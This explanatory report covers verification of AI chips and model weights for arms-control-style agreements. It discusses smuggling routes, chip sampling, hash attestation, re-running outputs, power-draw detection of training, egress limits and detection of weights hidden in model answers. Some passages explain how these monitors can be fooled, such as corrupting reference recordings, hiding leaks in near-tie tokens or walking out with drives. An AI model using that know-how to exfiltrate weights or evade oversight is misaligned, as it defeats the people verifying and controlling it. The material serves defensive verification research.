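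The US bill is the Chip Security Act. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress normally passes the defence bill every year but had not yet passed this one.

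The bill requires less than the phrase "location tracking" suggests. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one, as would timing a chip's reply to a signal. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a buyer might bring chips back to the site before the auditors arrive. This is a serious weakness, although the department could still choose surprise visits.

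The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, though he has nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Both sides could be right, since a system that catches careless resellers is feasible now, but one that withstands a state's attempts to defeat it may not be.

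### What the smuggling cases show

*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes five US prosecutions over alleged attempts to move Nvidia equipment into China. The alleged methods include using companies that appeared legitimate, routing goods through Southeast Asia and relabelling them. The records also describe an inspection involving 2,107 servers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reviews four federal cases and finds a similar pattern of shell companies and false paperwork, involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

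These are allegations, and they cover only shipments that investigators noticed, so they can't show how much equipment gets through. They do suggest that the handover to the buyer is the weakest. If the buyer on the invoice is a front, a server can reach the wrong customer with its seal intact, its serial number correct and no key extracted from its chips.

Relabelling servers is a form of the transfer attack on tags. An inspector who has to check 2,107 servers in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has less than 15 seconds for each. That is long enough to read a label, but not to check whether the server contains the right chips, or any chips. The inspector would do better to pick a few servers at random, open them and test the keys.

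In the continuing investigations, prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### How many chips to check

Random checks are far more effective for chips than for warheads. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips are missing, about 299 checks would give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip, according to the sampling formula used for warhead containers. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 50 hours, or a few days for a small team.

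| Chips missing, out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 |
| 100 | 2,951 |
| 10 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A warhead treaty may have to plan for the last row of the table, but one missing AI chip hardly matters. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a treaty limited to the same work could plan for the first row. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the treaty will have to plan for a lower row, and inspectors' work grows almost tenfold with each of the first two steps down.

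The number of servers inspectors must visit also depends on how the missing chips were spread among them. A cheat would probably remove whole servers, because that is easier and leaves fewer gaps. If the 1,000 chips came from 125 of the 12,500 servers, inspectors would have to visit nearly 300 servers. If the cheat took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, they would need to visit fewer than 40, provided they checked all eight chips in each.

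These numbers hold only if any chip can come up in the sample. If the owner puts a tenth of the racks off limits to protect a customer's secrets, all 1,000 gaps could be in those racks, and the inspectors would find none of them even if they checked the other 90,000 chips. Advance notice of a visit weakens the check in a similar way.

Inspectors who spot a decoy only half the time need about 600 checks, and inspectors who read only labels will never catch a decoy with a convincing label.

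Even an honest owner will have some chips missing from their racks. If 1% of 100,000 chips are away for repair on any given day, a sample of 299 will include about three of the 1,000 missing chips. Inspectors have to check whether each one is at a repair shop before they can treat its absence as evidence of diversion, so the repair log needs as much protection as the register.

Electronic checks could do part of this work. Inspectors could test all 100,000 keys within a few minutes, too fast for an owner to move chips between sites to be counted twice. They could then use the 299 physical checks to find out whether the keys were still in the chips. Each method makes up for the other's main weakness, but the computer that holds the public keys becomes an obvious target.

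### Chips that nobody registered

Sampling from a register cannot find a chip that was never in it. A warhead treaty has the same problem with secret stockpiles, but the world's AI chips already belong to many private owners, and nobody has kept a central list of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work for firms that had no reason to announce them. But 500,000 would be enough for 500 secret clusters of 1,000 chips each, and inspectors checking declared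 data centres for missing chips would not find them.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, either. Epoch AI has identified buildings that hold about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task that would depend a good deal on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

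If states tracked all new production, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of an agreement. Every year without tracking adds to the stock they would then have to find. Hidden chips would become less useful over time, because old chips fail and newer ones outperform them, whereas a plutonium core stays dangerous for decades. It is unclear whether hidden chips would lose their value faster than developers learned to do more with them.

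### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

The first argument for this sort of inspection is that hostile states have accepted it before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses three types of nuclear agreement as a case study for large-scale AI development. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* describes American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. A chip packaging plant would be a natural place for a similar inspection post, although almost any parcel is big enough to hold a chip.

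In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon find the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons troubled but think verification is one area where it helps. They complain that writers on AI often confuse the IAEA's safeguards with arms control verification, in which states judge each other's compliance under rules they have negotiated.

Chip custody combines elements of safeguards and arms control. Planning to detect the loss of 1,000 chips, regardless of which ones, follows the safeguards approach, which looks for the loss of a significant quantity of interchangeable material. But a US–China agreement would be arms control, and each side would have to open its own data centres to get into the other's. Inspectors could apply the IAEA's sampling methods well enough, but they would not automatically have its right of access, which they would need to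 draw a random sample.

Panda and McKeon also say that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The glitter tag supports their view, since it is more than 35 years old and no US–Russian treaty has yet used it to follow a warhead through dismantlement. Better seals for servers would not by themselves remove political obstacles to verification.

They advise against planning for the worst case. For chips, this advice partly bears on which row of the sampling table a government chooses. A government that insists on detecting a single missing chip needs 95,000 checks and will probably get no agreement. But so many chips have no known owner that the worst case can't be dismissed.

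Koopmanschap and Barten call definitions "really annoying (and critical)". The British and Norwegian teams, for example, disagreed about whether "the facility" included the changing rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis and don't settle whether someone could break an agreement by using enough of them. Negotiators would have to decide this, because the answer determines whether the register has to include home computers.

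## Keeping track of model weights after evaluation

An AI chip can be in only one place at a time, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Suppose a government institute tests a model in January and finds that it refuses to help with biological weapons. By June, the developer is serving a model of the same name to millions of people. The institute wants to know whether this is the model it tested. It may also want to know whether anyone else has a copy, perhaps one running without safeguards.

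Confirming that a warhead is still in its sealed container also shows that it isn't somewhere else. For model weights, custody methods can give good evidence that the running model is the one that was evaluated, because they detect changes to it. But an intact original is no evidence that nobody has copied it, since copying a file leaves the original unchanged. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, other copies certainly exist.

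### Matching the running model to the evaluated one

The basic tool is a hash, the kind of short code that the Warhead Passport uses for its records. A common hash function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which fit on one line of text. Changing one weight out of 500 billion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The check would work as follows:

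1. The evaluator computes the hash of the weights it is about to test.
2. After the tests, it writes a record containing the hash, the results, the date and the software versions, and signs the record so that any later change would be detectable.
3. The operator later loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the hardware designed to run only approved code and keep other software out. The approved code hashes the weights as they load.
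4. The evaluator sends a random number. The hardware replies with an attestation, which signs that number together with the hashes of the weights and the code. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old reply.
5. The evaluator compares these hashes with the signed record.

Scher and Thiergart suggest establishing a model's authenticity by running the same weights and code in a trusted environment during both evaluation and deployment. The code matters because the same weights can behave quite differently if someone removes a safety filter. The evaluator also needs an attestation during the original tests. Otherwise, an institute that tests a model over the internet has only the developer's word that the hash in the record belongs to that model.

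Unlike a radiation measurement, a hash reveals essentially nothing about the design, so a developer could give it to a rival government without an information barrier. The attestation is the weaker part because it depends on the chip's own security, which is doubtful against a determined state.

The records also depend on the cryptography behind them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or mention hashes or signatures, so it is unclear from the announcement whether any particular weight record is at risk. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards include signature methods, which would be a sensible choice for a record that has to last for years.

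### When the weights change for good reasons

Developers often change a model's weights after evaluation, which also changes their hash. They may fine-tune the model, training it a little more on new examples, or store its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. A model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per weight and 250 gigabytes at 4 bits.

The new hash does not show how much the model's behaviour has changed. Storing the weights at lower precision may barely affect the model's answers, while a short round of fine-tuning might remove its refusals. The evaluator would see a mismatch in both cases, much as a broken seal looks the same whether the cause was an accident or a theft.

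A signed record of permitted changes would help explain why the hashes don't match. Each entry would give the old hash, the operation, the new hash and the person who approved it. This resembles the inspectors' log that links a warhead's old seal number to the new seals on its parts. If the change was to the weights' numerical precision, an evaluator with the original weights could repeat the conversion and check whether the result has the recorded hash. The agreement would also have to specify which changes require new safety tests.

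Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it takes much more computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the work into blocks and recording hashes at their boundaries. A client can then re-run selected blocks in a trusted environment, without repeating the earlier ones, and compare the results with the record, allowing for small rounding differences. The company doing the fine-tuning computes the hashes itself, so they are useful only if somebody re-runs some of the blocks. A match would show only that the declared fine-tuning took place, not that the resulting model is safe.

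### Re-running a sample of the outputs

An evaluator that doesn't want to rely entirely on a chip's own report of which weights it is running can check the model's responses. The operator logs every request and response, and the evaluator re-runs a random sample of the requests with the evaluated weights on a computer it trusts, then compares the results with the log.

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it scores every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A number called the seed determines all the random choices, so an evaluator with the same weights, request and seed should get the same tokens.

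Rounding can upset this. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and different chips add numbers in different orders. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, the same model with the same input and seed can therefore give different outputs on different chips.

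Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how far an output strays from what the evaluator would have produced. Many systems pick a token by adding seeded random noise to each score and taking the highest total. If the operator returned token $s$ but the evaluator's calculation favours token $v$, the difference is:

$$\delta=(\ell_v+Tg_v)-(\ell_s+Tg_s)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the noise, and $T$ sets how much randomness to use. $\delta$ is zero if the tokens match and small if rounding reversed a near-tie. A large $\delta$ is harder to explain innocently. The evaluator averages $\delta$ over many tokens.

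The team tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the operator was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a 4-bit version from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text. Lowering the precision of only the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method worked less well when it had to accept honest answers from several types of chip. In that case, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in the largest model's randomness setting.

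The four main alterations in these tests did not include fine-tuning. This is a significant gap because a model fine-tuned to misbehave only on rare requests might closely match the original on nearly everything in a random sample.

Evaluators may be able to drop the allowance for rounding altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary AI software usually reproduces results down to the last bit if the evaluator knows enough about the original run. The operator has to record the chip type, the exact weights at the precision used, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together at each step. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

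Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Because the program can be this exact, even a single mismatch is worth investigating, though a mistake in the operator's record could also cause one.

The evaluator checks only a sample, as inspectors do in a large store of containers. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random samples give a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if an operator uses a different model for only ten of 10 million requests, the same number of samples gives about a 0.3% chance of catching it. The method can therefore detect widespread substitution but is unlikely to catch a single dangerous request. Cankaya's experiments covered running models on Nvidia chips, but not training them. The imitation program also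 did not cover the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, in which only part of the model handles each token.

Re-running outputs has two other drawbacks. The evaluator can check only the requests that the operator logged, and it needs a copy of the weights. That extra copy makes the copying problem slightly worse, unless the evaluator's computer is inside the same protected site.

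### Listening to the power supply

Power measurements can reveal work that never appears in the log. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained a program to recognize the current patterns when the chip was idle or running a model. The program raised an alarm whenever the current departed from these patterns for several seconds.

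Kimpson tried to hide training by mixing it with permitted work, varying its timing or limiting the chip's power. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between training and normal use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The chip generated text for less than half an hour, so the true false alarm rate during text generation could be as high as about six an hour.

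This check could expose an operator who fine-tunes the evaluated model on a monitored chip. But it probably couldn't tell the evaluated weights from a fine-tuned version, because the chip does the same arithmetic for both, with slightly different numbers.

The reference recording is also a weak point, as it is for warhead templates. When Kimpson added 18 short periods of training to the 340 periods that set the alarm threshold, the program stopped detecting the hardest-to-spot training run and raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem. NuDiVe's inspectors avoided a similar problem by measuring background radiation in the corridor. For a chip, inspectors would have to watch the operator make the reference recording. They should also test the alarm later with disguised training, because the program still caught undisguised training after its threshold was corrupted.

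All of this involved one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the power draw of a whole facility, but they used simulated workloads. They note that the power equipment might filter out the rhythm that reveals training.

### Limiting what leaves the building

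None of these checks shows whether someone has copied the weights. The nearest equivalent to a portal monitor is a device on every cable that leaves the data centre. A portal monitor can detect plutonium by its radiation, but encrypted weights look much like any other encrypted data. The simplest device therefore limits how much data leaves, regardless of its content.

This works because weights are large and text is small. One megabyte a second is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of English text a second. A one-terabyte file would take:

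$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s}}=10^6\ \text{s}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

If inspectors know that the limit held for five days, they know that at most 432 gigabytes, less than half the file, went out over the network. They can conclude that no complete, uncompressed copy left that way in that time. The limit has to cover all the cables together, because ten cables at one megabyte a second each could carry the file out in little more than a day.

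A thief could also shrink the file first. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 makes a somewhat less accurate model that may be good enough for the thief's purpose:

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte (16-bit) | 250 gigabytes (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

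The limit also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a storage drive in their pocket. Searches and cameras would help, but a single failure could be enough for the weights to leak.

Copies made before monitoring began are an even harder problem. The weights may already be on the training computers, in a backup or on a researcher's machine, and even a perfect record of outgoing data would not show copies made before the record started. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by monitoring the model from the start of its training and keeping a register of authorised copies, but they would still depend on the developer to declare every copy.

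### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A limit on outgoing data slows a leak but does not prevent it. A thief inside the data centre could still send the weights out gradually by hiding them in the model's answers to customers. Where several next tokens are plausible, the thief can encode part of the weights in the choice between them, and an accomplice posing as a customer can collect the answers.

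*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that intercepts all traffic at the edge of a data centre and records hashes of it. A secure computer can later check the data that matches those hashes without showing it directly to the inspectors. The paper leaves the search for secret transmitters to others and assumes that the operator can't hide much information in the monitored traffic.

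Re-running the answers can help justify that assumption, because a known random seed nearly determines each next token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that this could cut the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic for a model with 30 billion weights. If a data centre sent out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If traffic were also limited to one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than six years, compared with 11.6 days under that limit alone.

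These estimates assume secure logs, a checking computer that hasn't been compromised and a sample that the thief can't predict. They also exclude physical theft and signals outside the normal network traffic. Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how to combine the evidence from suspicious tokens to decide when to raise an alarm, which matters because answers that carry no stolen data contain mismatches too.

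*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple version that raises the alarm at one sufficiently strange token. It went off in nearly every honest series of answers and missed one type of theft completely. Counting every mismatch would not have worked either, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

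Their alternative gathers evidence gradually and gives more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. In simplified form, a score $E$ starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

$$E_{\text{new}}=E_{\text{old}}\times\big(1+\lambda(A-q)\big)$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The system uses trusted recordings to estimate $q$, a cautious upper limit on how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. It also chooses $\lambda$, which controls how strongly each answer affects the score, before seeing the answer. If $q$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 4, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 4.6 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. If 10% of an honest server's answers contain a suspicious mismatch, the multiplier averages exactly 1.

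Because an honest operator's score does not tend to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The team sets the alarm at 200 and allows another 0.5% for a bad estimate of $q$, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. This is much better for a treaty than a fixed error rate per answer, which would eventually produce a false accusation. The guarantee holds only while the requests, model and equipment resemble those in the trusted recordings.

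In tests on four models, the alarm detected every simulated theft by someone who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms in the honest series. A thief who knew the seed could hide the leak in near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. Against such a thief, the alarm caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token every time for one model, but for another it missed a leak of about 0.030 bits per token throughout the 250-answer test.

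At that rate, a thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to move a terabyte, but only about 8,400 to move a 256-bit cryptographic key. The method therefore protects large files much better than small secrets.

### Finding a copy by the chips it needs

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, so tracking chips could limit what the thief can do with it. But running a finished model can take far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model. In a register of 100,000 chips, 299 random checks would probably find at least one missing chip if 1,000 were gone, but if only 16 were gone, the chance would be about 5%.
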